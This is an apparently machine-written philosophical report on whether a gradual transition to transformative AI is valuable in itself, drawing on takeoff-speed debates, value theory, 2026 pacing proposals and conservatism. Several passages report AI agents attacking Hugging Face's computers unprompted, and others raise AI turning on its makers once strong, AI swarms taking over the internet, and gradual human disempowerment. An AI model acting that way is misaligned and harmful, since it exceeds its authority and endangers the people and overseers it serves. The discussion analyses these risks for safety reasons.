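# Whether gradual change has value of its own in the transition to transformative AI

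## What does it mean to value a gradual AI transition for its own sake?

Transformative AI is AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Many people who expect it hope the change will come slowly, mostly because that would give researchers time to find faults in the systems, governments time to write laws, and workers time to learn new trades. Some also suspect that gradual change is good in itself. On this view, a sudden leap would cut people off from life as humans have known it, which would be a loss even if it harmed nobody.

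It is hard to say whether a slow AI transition is good in itself, because "slow" has several meanings in discussions of AI and "good in itself" has several in philosophy.

According to *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, Ajeya Cotra, who forecasts AI progress, thinks of transformative AI as software that would make the world economy grow ten times as fast if people used it wherever it was profitable. World output now grows by roughly 3 percent a year, which doubles it in about 23 years. At 30 percent, it would double in less than three. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes a similar speedup in research, in which AI that could do the work of human researchers would probably compress decades of scientific and technological development into years or months.

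### How fast is a fast takeoff?

Takeoff is the passage from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond human ability. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Superintelligence* (2014), treated its speed as a ratio, which the reading guide *Superintelligence 6* gives in this form:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort that goes into making a system smarter, and recalcitrance is how strongly the system resists that effort. Bostrom expected effort to rise once AI reached human level, because success would attract interest and money. It would rise faster still after what he called crossover, the point where the AI contributes more to its own improvement than people outside it do. Each gain in ability then adds to the effort behind the next, so progress speeds up unless the difficulty rises just as quickly.

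Bostrom sorted takeoffs by how long they last. A fast takeoff takes minutes to days, a moderate one months or years, and a slow one decades or centuries. He thought a fast or moderate takeoff was likely but did not rule out a slow one. Cotton-Barratt and Ord used only two categories, with a fast takeoff lasting days, weeks or months and a slow one lasting years or decades. A five-year takeoff is therefore moderate under Bostrom's definition and slow under theirs. This report uses their simpler definitions of "fast takeoff" and "slow takeoff", except when discussing an author who uses the terms differently.

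Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, did mean something else. In a 2018 essay, "Takeoff Speeds", he proposed an economic yardstick. As Kokotajlo explains in an analysis for the research group AI Impacts, Christiano counts a takeoff as slow if world output completes a four-year doubling before it first doubles within a single year. (Likewise, an eight-year doubling has to come before a two-year one.)

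Output that doubles in four years grows about 19 percent a year, six times the present rate. Suppose that output takes sixteen years to double, then eight, then four, two and one. This takeoff is still slow by Christiano's definition. Yet in its last seven years, less time than a child spends in school, output rises eightfold, which would take about seventy years at 3 percent growth.

The definition fits the historical pattern of acceleration better than these figures suggest. Kokotajlo searched historical estimates of gross world product, mostly from a series by J. Bradford DeLong that starts at one million BC, for any time when the economy doubled in some number of years without having already doubled in four times that number. He found one case between 4000 and 3000 BC and a less certain one between 10,000 and 4000 BC, around the start of agriculture, where records are sparse. The industrial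 revolution was not one of his cases. So a takeoff can be "slow" in Christiano's sense, and no more abrupt relative to earlier growth than the industrial revolution was, and still reach growth rates that nobody has ever lived through.

World output is also a debatable measure. *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast* points out that AI might improve steadily for years but have little effect on the economy until it was nearly transformative. Christiano's measure would then show a fast takeoff even though the technology had developed slowly. Somebody who cares about being cut off from a familiar way of life is concerned with lived change, meaning change in how people live, and neither output nor the ability of AI systems quite measures that.

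### Duration, jumps and date

"Slow" can describe how long a transition lasts, whether it contains jumps, or when it happens. A transition can be slow in one of these senses but not another, and confusing them has caused a good deal of trouble in the AI literature.

In *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Raemon complains that people in the field say "slow" when they mean "smooth". He had long assumed that a slow takeoff took more calendar time, but he weakly expects a smooth takeoff to finish sooner than a sharp one, because AI would help with AI research throughout a smooth takeoff but only near the end of a sharp one. *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* makes the point with graphs in which the curve of a "slow" takeoff is higher at every date than the curve of a "fast" one.

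*Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* defines a jump, or discontinuity, as a sudden step in what AI can do or in the rate at which its ability grows. It uses weapons to illustrate the difference between continuous progress and a jump. The development of guns looks roughly continuous, even though it involved many separate inventions. Early guns were worse than crossbows, the arquebus was better in some ways and worse in others, and muskets and rifles followed. Nuclear weapons were a jump, because a fission chain reaction does not happen at all until many breakthroughs are in place together. A transition without jumps can be short or long. Christiano expected AI that could drive 50 percent annual growth to precede AI that could drive 100 percent by some years, but the takeoff would still count as continuous if the gap were much shorter.

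When the transition happens is also a separate question from how gradual it is. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has written that the safest combination is an early start and a slow takeoff. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* reconstructs the case for his view. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI with roughly human ability across a wide range of tasks.) Much of the case depends on "compute overhang", a stock of computing power that developers have not yet used and could apply all at once. A moratorium on large training runs would let this stock grow, and progress might jump when the moratorium ended. On this argument, a pause can delay the transition but make it less gradual.

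A transition can be long delayed without being gradual. Suppose, as an extreme example, that a government bans advanced AI for ten years, and that every change AI will ever bring arrives in the month after the ban ends. On the last day of the ban, citizens live much as they did ten years earlier, and a month later almost nothing is familiar. Now suppose that a second country has no ban, and the same changes arrive over the same ten years, a little each month. Both countries finish the transition at nearly the same date, so a wish for AI to come late gives no reason to choose between them. Anyone who would still rather live in the second country wants the change to be gradual.

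A transition is gradual when it happens in many small steps with time between them. Being long or smooth is not enough, since a long transition could consist of two enormous jumps fifty years apart, and a smooth one could be over in a week.

### Kinds of value

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* introduces its subject by asking why it is good to help people in need. One answer is that it is good for them to get what they need, and perhaps that is good because it pleases them. If we keep asking why, we eventually reach something we can only say is just good. That thing has final value, which means it is valuable for its own sake. The things earlier in the chain have instrumental value because of what they bring about.

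Someone who wants a slow takeoff can be asked the same questions. They might answer that a slow takeoff is good because it gives engineers time to test each system, that testing is good because it prevents disasters, and that preventing disasters is good because people then go on living, and living well. By the second answer, slowness is no longer part of the reason. Someone who believes slowness has final value has to end the questioning much earlier, by saying that gradual change is a better way for the world to change, whatever else it brings.

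Constitutive value lies between these positions. Turn-taking, for example, is part of what a conversation is, so nobody could have a conversation without it. If conversation is worth having for its own sake, turn-taking has value as a necessary part of it, though it might be worth nothing outside conversation. Gradualness could likewise have value as a necessary part of something else, such as a people's shaping its own future. The blog post *Three (or Four) Distinctions in Goodness* (2009) makes a related distinction between things that are of ultimate concern and things that contribute value to something larger.

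People who claim that gradualness is valuable in itself usually say "intrinsic value", but they nearly always mean final value, the value something has as an end, and they need nothing stronger. Korsgaard (1983), in *Two distinctions in goodness*, showed that philosophers had merged the contrast between ends and means with the contrast between things that have their goodness in themselves and things that get it from elsewhere. Langton (2007) reports a stronger version of the charge, that moral philosophy got into a mess by overlooking the difference. People treasure a memento, for example, for its own sake and not as a tool, yet its value depends on its connection with somebody they care about, and an exact copy from a shop would not do. Wlodek Rabinowicz and Toni Rønnow-Rasmussen, in *A Distinction in Value* (1999), credit Korsgaard and others with the general claim that some final values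 are not intrinsic in the strict sense.

The claim that gradualness has final value probably depends on Korsgaard's distinction between being valuable for its own sake (final value) and being valuable because of internal properties alone (intrinsic value). Whether a change is gradual seems to depend on who goes through it. Thirty years is ample time for a parliament to revise a law repeatedly, but barely enough for one generation to grow up. If only internal properties could give a thing final value, gradualness relative to us could not have it. Korsgaard's distinction removes that obstacle. It also allows gradual change to be a final good even if it is good only because people care about it. A philosopher who conflated final with intrinsic value would conclude instead that gradual change is merely a means to satisfying those people. On Korsgaard's account, Moore and Kant disagreed about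 whether anything can be a final good because people take an interest in it.

G. E. Moore also proposed testing for intrinsic value by asking which things would be good if they existed "in absolute isolation". Gradualness alone does badly on this test. A universe containing only a cliff that wears away over a million years seems no better than one containing only an identical cliff that collapses in a second. But a memento would do just as badly, since isolation removes the connection that gave it value. The result therefore counts only against the crudest version of the claim.

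The American philosopher Roderick Chisholm later recast the test by asking what attitude would be fitting toward a state of affairs contemplated without regard to its circumstances or consequences. This version suits the present question better, because the state of affairs can be a whole stretch of history with people in it. It needs to be applied carefully, because people can have a reason to value something that is not good. For example, philosophers have imagined an evil demon who threatens people with severe suffering unless they value him for his own sake. Similarly, a society that revered slow change might take fewer foolish risks with AI, which would be a reason to encourage the reverence but not evidence that slow change has final value.

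### Two histories

The cleanest way to test whether gradual change has final value is to ask whether a gradual history would be better than a sudden one if everything else were equal. Suppose two histories of the next forty years begin in the same world and end in the same one, with the same AI systems, medicine, institutions and people alive. The chance of catastrophe along the way is also the same. In the gradual history, the changes come in small steps across the forty years. In the leap history, life goes on much as before until the whole change happens within a single month.

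For the comparison to be fair, both histories must provide the same total benefit. If both transitions begin on the same day, people in the leap history enjoy the full benefits for almost forty years while people in the gradual history are still waiting for most of them. If both transitions finish on the same day, people in the gradual history have had decades of partial benefits that the others went without. The leap should therefore happen somewhere in between. Suppose the yearly benefit in the gradual history rises in a straight line from 0 to 1 over the forty years, which gives a total of 20. A leap at the end of year 20 leaves twenty years at the full benefit of 1, which also totals 20. (If the gradual benefits follow some other rising curve, a different leap date will balance them.) Even with equal totals, individuals can fare differently, since somebody who dies in year fifteen gets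 some of the benefits in the gradual history and none in the leap. So it is best to assume as well that everybody alive at the start lives to the end, and that each person's lifetime total is the same in both histories.

Even then, the end states cannot match in every detail, because survivors of a gradual transition would remember different things from survivors of a sudden one. If memories of a sudden transition would distress people, that is an instrumental reason to avoid it. The comparison can still work if we imagine that both sets of memories are equally easy to live with, then ask again whether the gradual transition is better.

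The word "outcome" causes more serious trouble because it can mean either the final state or everything that happens from the first day to the last. If it means the final state, the two histories have the same outcome, and anybody who prefers the gradual one must value something besides outcomes. If it means everything that happens, the histories have different outcomes, and gradualness is one of the differences. A consequentialist, who judges actions wholly by how good their consequences are, can therefore consistently give weight to gradualness by ranking whole histories and not only their final states. The dispute is about whether gradualness adds anything to a history's value once its other good and bad features are equal, rather than about whether outcomes are all that matter.

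People can disagree about which features the two histories should share. Suppose a defender of gradualness says it is valuable because people come to understand each stage before the next arrives. If the comparison gives both histories the same understanding, the defender will object that it has removed the very thing at issue. If it gives the gradual history more, an opponent will answer that understanding is the real good and slowness only a way of getting it. We can settle this by asking whether a leap could, even in principle, deliver the same good. If people could wake up the day after the leap with exactly the understanding that forty years would have given them, then gradualness was a means to it. If the idea makes no sense, because part of what people valued was working it out stage by stage, then gradualness has constitutive value. The comparison should therefore hold equal whatever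 gradualness merely causes, but let the histories differ in whatever gradualness is a necessary part of. People will disagree about which goods are of which kind, and much of the argument over gradual change is about this.

Someone who prefers the gradual history may also mean either that it is better for the people who live in it, as health is good for the person who has it, or that it is a better history regardless of who benefits. The Stanford Encyclopedia illustrates the difference with a villain, whose health is good for him but might still be a bad thing. Korsgaard also separates the goodness that makes a thing worthy of choice from the rightness of actions and policies. Even if gradualness has final value, it does not follow that a company that moves fast does wrong.

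### Who has come near the claim

Cotton-Barratt and Ord noticed that people had argued much more about which speed of takeoff was likely than about which was desirable. They favored slow takeoffs, but every reason they gave concerns the chance of a good result. Altman comes a little closer to valuing gradual change for its own sake, since one of his reasons for wanting a slow takeoff is that it would give people more time to work out "how to adapt". *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* develops this idea and suggests that one might see the process as a kind of coevolution between humans and AI. The post values adaptation because it may make the population more resilient, but somebody could also value coevolution for its own sake, as a way for people to remain participants in what happens to them.

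The theory of value offers the claim only indirect support. The Stanford Encyclopedia reproduces one of the most comprehensive lists of intrinsic goods, drawn up by the American moral philosopher William Frankena. The list includes life, consciousness, knowledge, beauty, friendship, freedom and good reputation, but not gradualness. A defender might try to derive the value of gradualness from two items that are on the list, "peace, security" and harmony and proportion in one's own life. But Frankena also lists "adventure and novelty", and a sudden transition would bring plenty of both.

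## How much of the case for a slow transition is about outcomes?

Almost all of the published case for a slow transition is about outcomes. The reasons people give are good, but some support waiting at a particular point and others support small steps. There are also reasons to think a slow transition could end worse than a fast one.

### What the extra time is for

Safety researchers do better work when they can study something close to the system they are worried about. Cotton-Barratt and Ord call today's research nearsighted, because nobody knows what form advanced AI will take, and current work may not help with the problem that eventually arrives. In a slow takeoff, researchers would have a period when they understood that problem much better. Cotton-Barratt and Ord guess that this could make their research several times more valuable.

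Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, similarly argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei 2026) that a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because the models of that time could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone effectively. Studying them to learn about later dangers would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks today's models are worth studying, and that an extra year or two with them, before AI reaches critical levels of ability, could greatly reduce the risk. If so, an extra month is far more useful at some stages than at others. The best schedule might be to move quickly until AI systems resemble the dangerous ones and then stay at that level for a long time, which would be slow but not especially gradual.

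Cotton-Barratt and Ord put more weight on how many people would join the effort. In a slow takeoff, they expect public support for AI safety to grow until it at least matches support for work on climate change, and the total amount of safety work might grow by a factor of hundreds. Some research has to be done in sequence because one result builds on another, so extra people can't speed it up much. But they expect the quantity of work to matter more, and a slower takeoff also leaves more time for sequential research. These are only guesses, but gains in usefulness and quantity multiply. If research became three times as useful and there were a hundred times as much of it, the total benefit would be three hundred times as large, minus whatever people wasted by duplicating each other's work.

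They therefore suggest that perhaps we should prefer an AI that imitates the brain, even though it would be harder to understand and control than one with a clear internal structure, because it might be worse at redesigning itself. That would make a fast takeoff less likely.

Institutions need time too. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares them to Treebeard, the tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello to another tree. In *Better Futures* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill suggests slowing the "intelligence explosion", the period when AI does AI research and each advance speeds up the next. Decisions about who controls advanced AI, what rights AI systems have and who may use the resources of space could all fall within that period. Slowing it would delay many of these decisions at once, giving people and institutions more time to understand what was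 happening and respond.

The obvious obstacle, MacAskill says, is that a country that promised to go slowly could gain a great deal by breaking its promise. But he thinks most leaders would want to slow down a very rapid explosion, because an economy that doubled every six months would threaten whoever was in power. He also thinks rivals would soon find out about any cheating. All his reasons concern where the world ends up. In a footnote, he sets aside whether reaching a great future intrinsically requires a good process.

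The policy analyst Samuel Hammond, whom the blogger Zvi quotes in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, comes closer to asking for gradualness itself. He says that until recently, the slowness of human work created natural buffers between AI models. Once companies fully automate their research, he expects a gain as large as the one from OpenAI's GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.6 at least every 24 hours. Such gains used to take three to six months. He wants companies to create artificial buffers between the big steps. He is asking for time between steps rather than a later arrival, but he wants that time so that society can adapt and safety research can catch up.

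Small steps also make mistakes easier to survive. If each system differs only a little from the last, engineers already know roughly how it will behave, and a fault is likely to appear first in a system too weak to do much harm. Something like this happened in July 2026, when a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, though nobody had asked them to. The attack hurt no one and did little economic damage. Amodei thinks a more capable swarm with the same fault could have caused a catastrophe, and he worries that within six to twelve months such a swarm could take over the entire internet. If AI had skipped the July agents' level of ability, people would have discovered the fault in a stronger swarm. This supports gradual change more than delay, because a leap after a ten-year wait would give no such warning.

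Slowness might also keep power from falling to one group. Cotton-Barratt and Ord think a slow takeoff would probably leave several parties with advanced AI, since developers would license copies and their rivals would have time to catch up. They are not sure this is better overall, but it would preserve something closer to the present balance of power in the short term and make the world less dependent on any one AI, which might behave well only until it was strong enough to turn on its makers. MacAskill points out that slowing down could also concentrate power. One way to slow an intelligence explosion is for a single country to be so far ahead that it can stop and start, but that country could end up ruling everyone else. He therefore prefers versions in which the leader is a coalition of democracies, a global project, or a country with power divided among several companies and strong protections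 against a takeover.

### How slowness could make things worse

Small steps can escape scrutiny because they are small. Before the first atomic bomb test, physicists worked out whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and scientists at CERN later checked whether their particle collider could cause a disaster. People asked these questions in advance because there was a clear moment after which it would be too late. A slow takeoff may have no such moment. If it consists of a hundred steps, each with a 0.5 percent chance of catastrophe, no single step seems worth opposing, but together they carry a risk of about 39 percent. Far more people would probably try to stop a single leap if they thought it carried that much risk. Each uneventful step also makes the people who worried about it look alarmist, and a society that depends on AI will be reluctant to give any of it up.

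The events of 2026 count somewhat against this argument. The Hugging Face attack did little harm, yet Amodei names it as one of the two things that convinced him AI companies must slow down. He also admits that the attack is easy to dismiss because it did little harm, so it is hard to know how many such warnings people would heed.

Another argument is that a slow transition leaves people living with dangerous technology for longer. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) considers existential catastrophes, which would destroy humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. If a stage of technology carries a 1 percent chance of such a catastrophe each year, a society that spends twenty years at that stage runs a total risk of about 18 percent, compared with about 10 percent for one that spends ten. Richer societies are also willing to give up more for safety, so under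 good policy the risk may rise at first and later fall as a society grows. Faster growth then brings the safer period closer. The paper allows for exceptions when policy fails extremely badly or acceleration itself adds to the danger.

Whether this applies to AI depends on where the danger comes from. If it comes from being at a certain stage, such as one where AI can help people design a virus and nobody has good defenses, it would be better to pass through that stage quickly. But if it comes from moving to the next stage before anyone understands the present one, hurrying creates the danger. Amodei mostly fears the second. Trammell and Aschenbrenner also have in mind all technology accelerating together, so their argument applies less to a plan to slow AI while work on defenses continues at full speed.

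People might also lose control of their societies gradually. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a catastrophe that could happen without a leap in AI ability or any AI plotting against people. It starts from the fact that economies, states and cultures now serve human interests fairly well. They do so partly because people steer them deliberately, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, and partly because they need people, which may matter more. Labor receives about 60 percent of US output, and consumer spending is equivalent to about 70 percent of it. Even the cruelest governments of the past relied on people, and they eventually collapsed if they failed to support basic needs.

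AI could remove that need. A firm that insists on human decisions may lose out to one that lets AI decide, and workers who lose their wages also lose their influence as customers. A state funded by taxes on AI profits has little reason to care whether its citizens have a voice. People might try to use the state to protect their place in the economy, but by then companies would have more money to spend on changing policy and public opinion. In the milder version of this future, people remain wealthy and lose only their influence, while economic growth hides the loss. In the harsher version, people struggle to meet basic needs because AI systems outbid them for land and energy.

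One of these mechanisms seems to have a stronger effect in a slow transition. When people expect AI to take over a job in ten years, they have less reason to train for it, and firms have less reason to train them. Human skill then declines before AI takes over, whereas a sudden transition would leave little time for this.

For the most part, though, gradual disempowerment suggests that slowness is not enough, rather than that it makes things worse. The same competition would presumably push people aside in a fast transition too, only sooner. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, identifies uninterrupted progress in AI as an assumption they share. If people could stop between steps, they might notice what they were losing and refuse the next one. Kulveit and colleagues argue, however, that those who refuse will lose out to those who don't. On their view,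 time between steps helps only if people can coordinate well enough to use it.

According to a gloomier argument, even a fairly smooth takeoff would kill or displace most people within ten to eighty years. Its optimistic assumptions are that AI systems are somewhat kind, that experiments on near-human systems reveal a good deal about stronger ones, and that defenses stop any AI that tries to take over the world. Its other assumptions are that no authority can halt AI development everywhere and that nobody fully solves alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to want what people want.

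The trouble comes from competition among digital minds, which can copy and alter themselves. Some will want to spread as fast as possible, and their descendants will inherit that wish and end up with more resources. While the solar system still has plenty of unclaimed resources, kinder minds can leave room for humans and still compete. Once those resources run out, minds that use some of their own on slower and weaker creatures will be outcompeted by minds that don't. Digital minds might also go through hundreds or thousands of years of their own history in one calendar year, so a few decades would allow a great deal of selection.

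This is a guess about a complicated future, and its proponents hold it with only moderate confidence. If they are right, someone needs to build a lasting safeguard against such expansion while minds that care about people still have the advantage. A slow takeoff would help only if somebody used the time to do this. In another of the argument's bad outcomes, people survive but have to give up their humanity much faster than they would like, and the objection there is to the pace of change rather than to any deaths.

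### The calls to slow down in 2026

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and political tools for controlling the pace of automated AI research. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet, but they said that society might need more time to deal with emerging risks, develop security measures and strengthen oversight.

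The letter's critics were also concerned with outcomes. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, Zvi quotes Nate Soares of the research institute MIRI, who thought the signatories had badly understated the danger. Soares said that if engineers disagreed this much about whether a bridge would collapse, the authorities would close it immediately.

Some signatories explained what they wanted in more detail. Dean Ball of OpenAI said that he and most of the signatories he knew had in mind a temporary slowdown, to a rate of progress still much faster than today's. That is hard to reconcile with valuing gradual change for its own sake. His colleague Jason Wolfe wanted democratic processes to set the pace of AI, but voters could choose a fast one. Edward Hughes, chief scientist of Inherent, wrote that a technology benefits society only when people understand how they use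 it together, and that this understanding takes time.

A remark by Shantanu Jain of OpenAI probably comes closest to the claim that gradual change is good in itself. The Indian Express article *OpenAI, Google, Meta staff sign letter calling for mechanisms to pace AI* quotes him as saying that companies and countries have an interest in accelerating even if it is best for humanity "for the future to not arrive all at once". Jain was explaining why competition drives companies to go faster, and he doesn't say in the quotation why a sudden arrival would be worse. He could mean that it would be more dangerous, or that something would be wrong with it even if it were safe.

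Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* in September. He was worried about the Hugging Face attack, and also that AI had begun to speed up its own development. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he wanted to use the time for more careful operations, alignment, testing, and research into what happens inside AI models. He also gave a reason that goes beyond safety. He wrote that society must have a say in how people use AI, and that more time for public deliberation "is surely a good thing". On this view, a slower pace is good because it gives people time to deliberate.

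By November, Amodei had moved on to legislation. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, but wants to slow down enough to get through the most dangerous stretch safely. One of his proposals is a waiting period, initially of perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which developers could not use a much more capable model to improve later ones. This would put time between the steps, as gradualness requires, but he proposes it to protect against AI systems that build their successors without human involvement or understanding.

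The forecaster Eli Lifland thinks this is far too little. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) estimates that such a waiting period would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. He wants many years of slowdown, beginning with a pause as soon as possible, to prevent the development of AI that could destroy humanity until people know with high confidence how to build it safely. Zvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, also doubts that good engineering and moderate caution are enough, and complains that Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it. All three disagree about how much time safety requires, but even Lifland's main reason for a slowdown would no longer apply once people knew with high confidence how to build such AI safely.

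### Removing the reasons one by one

Each of these reasons gives a purpose for slowness, so we can imagine achieving that purpose in another way. Nobody can offer the guarantees in this table, but imagining them helps us see what people want from a slow transition.

| Reason for a slow transition | Guarantee that would remove it |
|---|---|
| Researchers need to study systems close to the final ones | A proof, which people have good grounds to trust, that the final system is safe |
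| More people will join the safety effort | The same proof, since it would leave them no safety work to do |
| Institutions need time to adapt | Laws, courts, schools and incomes that suit the new world from its first day |
| People need chances to correct mistakes | A way to undo any part of the change at little cost |
| Power might fall to one group | An unbreakable settlement that leaves power in at least as many hands as before |
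| The public needs time to deliberate | Assurance that the change is the one people would have chosen after full deliberation |

Similar guarantees would remove the arguments against a slow transition. If every system along the way is safe, living with the early ones for longer does no harm, and neither does taking small steps without much scrutiny. If people are certain to keep their influence even when nobody needs their labor, they have no reason to fear gradual disempowerment. And if the fast and slow transitions also bring the same total benefits, neither leads to better outcomes.

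Two of the guarantees may not fully serve their purpose in the table. A society that regretted a leap could restore its old laws and shut down its machines, but it could not make people forget the world they had seen. Someone worried about such changes would need the stronger guarantee that the leap contained nothing people would later want to undo.

The guarantee about deliberation raises a different problem, because some people want to make the decision themselves and would not be satisfied with a correct prediction of it. If self-government is good in itself, no prediction can replace it. But this might be a reason for delay rather than for gradual change, since a country could debate for years, vote, and then make the whole change overnight. Self-government requires small steps only if people cannot judge one stage until they have lived through the one before it.

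Suppose people have all these guarantees, have held their debate and have voted in favor. Tomorrow they will wake up in the world that forty years of gradual change would have produced. Some of them may still wish for the forty years. Part of that wish is probably leftover doubt about the outcome, since nobody has ever had guarantees like these, and it is hard to stop fearing a danger just because a thought experiment has ruled it out. But someone with no such doubts might want to see the stages in between, keep their present life a while longer, or change slowly enough to remain recognizably themselves. No guarantee about the final state would satisfy them, because they already believe it will be good.

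## Does valuing what already exists favour gradual change?

People who expect transformative AI to make the world better can still want to keep the present one, because it is already here and much of it is good. In *Rescuing Conservatism*, the political philosopher G. A. Cohen (2011), a socialist, defended a bias in favor of keeping what is valuable, even when something more valuable could replace it. Political conservatives, on a common account reported by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, distrust abstract reasoning and appeal to living tradition, while accepting limited reform. They have a reason to prefer small reforms, since nobody can foresee everything a large one would break. That reason would disappear if someone could guarantee the result, but Cohen's would still apply, because he thought we should often keep what we have even when we know that the alternative is better.

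### Cohen and his college

Michael Otsuka explains in his *Editor's Preface* to a posthumous collection of Cohen's writings that Cohen wrote the essay in response to a proposal that his college, All Souls, Oxford, accept outside funding. Cohen argued that All Souls should refuse changes that would destroy its identity, even if they would make it better at promoting research. He accepted other changes, as long as the college "remains what (but not therefore exactly as) it is".

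The essay covers three attitudes. One is to value a thing as the particular thing it is, not just for the amount of value in it. *Cohen's Conservatism and Human Enhancement* (Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu, 2013) illustrates this with Michelangelo's *David*. Suppose Michelangelo could have destroyed the finished statue and used its rare material to make an even more beautiful *Eve*. On Cohen's view he should have left *David* alone, because destroying it would treat it as a mere container for beauty. Another is to value a thing for its relation to oneself, as a bride values her wedding dress even if she could buy a finer one.

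Cohen also thought that people should accept some things as given rather than try to shape or control them. He imagined a man who has for some time been replacing the defective bits of his flesh, including parts of his brain, with perfect artificial substitutes, and he called the scene ghastly. One of Cohen's most vivid examples of a bad change is therefore a gradual one.

O'Brien (2021), in *Conservatism Reconsidered*, reconstructs the underlying principle as the claim that the existence of something valuable for its own sake is itself some reason to conserve it. O'Brien doubts that Cohen's examples favor this principle over ordinary theories of value, but thinks a case involving two mirrored histories does, at least for people who share Cohen's attitude.

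"Some reason" is a modest phrase, and Cohen meant it modestly. He thought that justice always trumps the bias, and that a large enough gain can outweigh it too. Ralf Bader, in a 2013 review of *Finding Oneself in the Other*, the collection that contains the essay, writes the condition as a formula. Let x be the value of the existing thing, y the value of its replacement, and Δ(x) the extra weight that the existing thing gets from the bias. We should replace it only if

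y − x > Δ(x)

Suppose a college is worth 100 and gets an extra weight of 10 because it already exists. It would be a mistake to replace it with something worth 105, but right to replace it with something worth 115. Cohen thought that even then we should regret losing the original.

### Which things deserve keeping?

In *Conservatisms about the Valuable*, Nebel (2021) distinguishes three views that people might call conservatism. They differ on which things we have reason to preserve and why.

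Existential conservatism is Cohen's own view, that we have reason to preserve any existing thing that is valuable for its own sake. Nebel thinks this covers too much. We have no reason to preserve a sandcastle forever, or to prolong a pleasant sensation when a more pleasant one is available. The view also goes wrong about restoring things. Suppose All Souls admits undergraduates, hosts kindergarten birthday parties and becomes a Christian rock record label. If the fellows could reverse these changes immediately afterward, Cohen would surely want them to. But if the new All Souls has any value of its own, existential conservatism gives them a reason to preserve it and no reason to bring the old college back. A leap to a world transformed by AI would raise this problem on a huge scale, because existential conservatism would favor the old way of life until the leap and the new one as soon as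 it existed.

Attitudinal conservatism, which Nebel attributes to the philosopher Samuel Scheffler, limits the reason to things that we actually value and that are worth valuing. It handles the record label case better. People take time to become attached to something, so the day after the change, the fellows still care about the old college and not yet about the new one. But the view seems to cover too little. Nebel doesn't value opera, yet he thinks it would be wrong to let it perish if he could easily prevent that. He also thinks we have reason to protect planets nobody has visited and great works of art nobody appreciates. In *Conservatism and Justified Attachment*, Quigley (2024) offers another account based on attachment. Severing an attachment is painful, which is a reason to favor a thing that somebody is attached to over a thing that nobody is.

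Nebel's own proposal is object-affecting conservatism, the view that if a thing is worth caring about for its own sake, we have reason to preserve it when, and because, its preservation is good for it. A friendship, for example, goes better if it continues than if it ends. On this view, we have no matching reason to create a replacement. Many philosophers think that it cannot be better for a person to come into existence than never to exist, and Nebel extends the point to things. The view need not imply that we have reason to preserve a sandcastle forever, since lasting forever may not be good for it. It applies to colleges and traditions only if they have a good of their own. Nebel is inclined to think that many such things do, but he doesn't insist on it.

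Reuben Sass (2021), in *Value Conservatism and Its Challenge to Consequentialism*, sets out how a consequentialist can try to explain Cohen's examples without any special principle. A thing's history can add to its final value, as it does for the pen that Lincoln used to sign the Emancipation Proclamation. The traditions of All Souls may have such value too, and they also raise morale. With these included, the old college may be worth more than its replacement, and then following Cohen's verdict maximizes value.

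Sass doesn't think the reply settles the matter. He suggests that a reason to preserve something can be stronger than the reason to create it. Suppose our reason to preserve a cathedral has a weight of 98, our reason to build an equally good one 90, and our reason to build a theme park 95. If we have a cathedral, we should keep it rather than replace it with the theme park, but if we have neither, we should build the theme park. Sass explains the difference by saying that we owe respect to a cultural heritage, and that people show this respect more by looking after what they have inherited than by adding to it.

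### From keeping things to changing slowly

None of these views mentions speed. To get from them to a preference for a gradual AI transition takes an argument along these lines:

1. Many existing practices, institutions and ways of life are finally valuable, so we have reason to keep them.
2. A sudden transition would destroy more of them than a gradual transition to the same end.
3. So we have reason to prefer the gradual transition.

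The first step is plausible on most of the views above. A village choir, a carpentry apprenticeship and a court where people judge other people all seem worth keeping, even if something more efficient could replace them.

The second step is probably mostly true. If working hours fall a little each year, the choir can move its rehearsals, but if half the village leaves in one month, it may never meet again. People also need time to notice which things they would miss. And a sudden change interrupts whatever is under way. Nebel suggests that it might be bad for a conversation or a musical performance to be cut short, even if another could then begin. A sudden transition would cut off many careers, lawsuits and research projects, whereas a gradual one could let most of them finish.

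However, gradual change can sometimes make it harder to preserve what already exists. A minority language can die over three generations because parents find it more useful to speak another language to their children. Its speakers don't see it disappear on any particular day. If a government banned the language overnight, they might fight for it and save it.

Even if the second step were always true, the argument would make gradual change valuable only as a means of protecting what already exists.

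### Holding the losses equal

The two forty-year histories from earlier can show whether conservatism gives any further reason to go slowly. Suppose the same thousand valuable practices disappear in each history. In the gradual history, 25 end each year, while in the leap history they all end together when the leap comes at the end of year 20.

In the gradual history, the losses are spread evenly over the forty years, so a practice lasts twenty years on average. In the leap history, each practice lasts exactly twenty years. Both histories therefore contain the same losses, and the practices last a total of 20,000 years in each. A conservative who cares about the practices has no obvious reason to prefer either.

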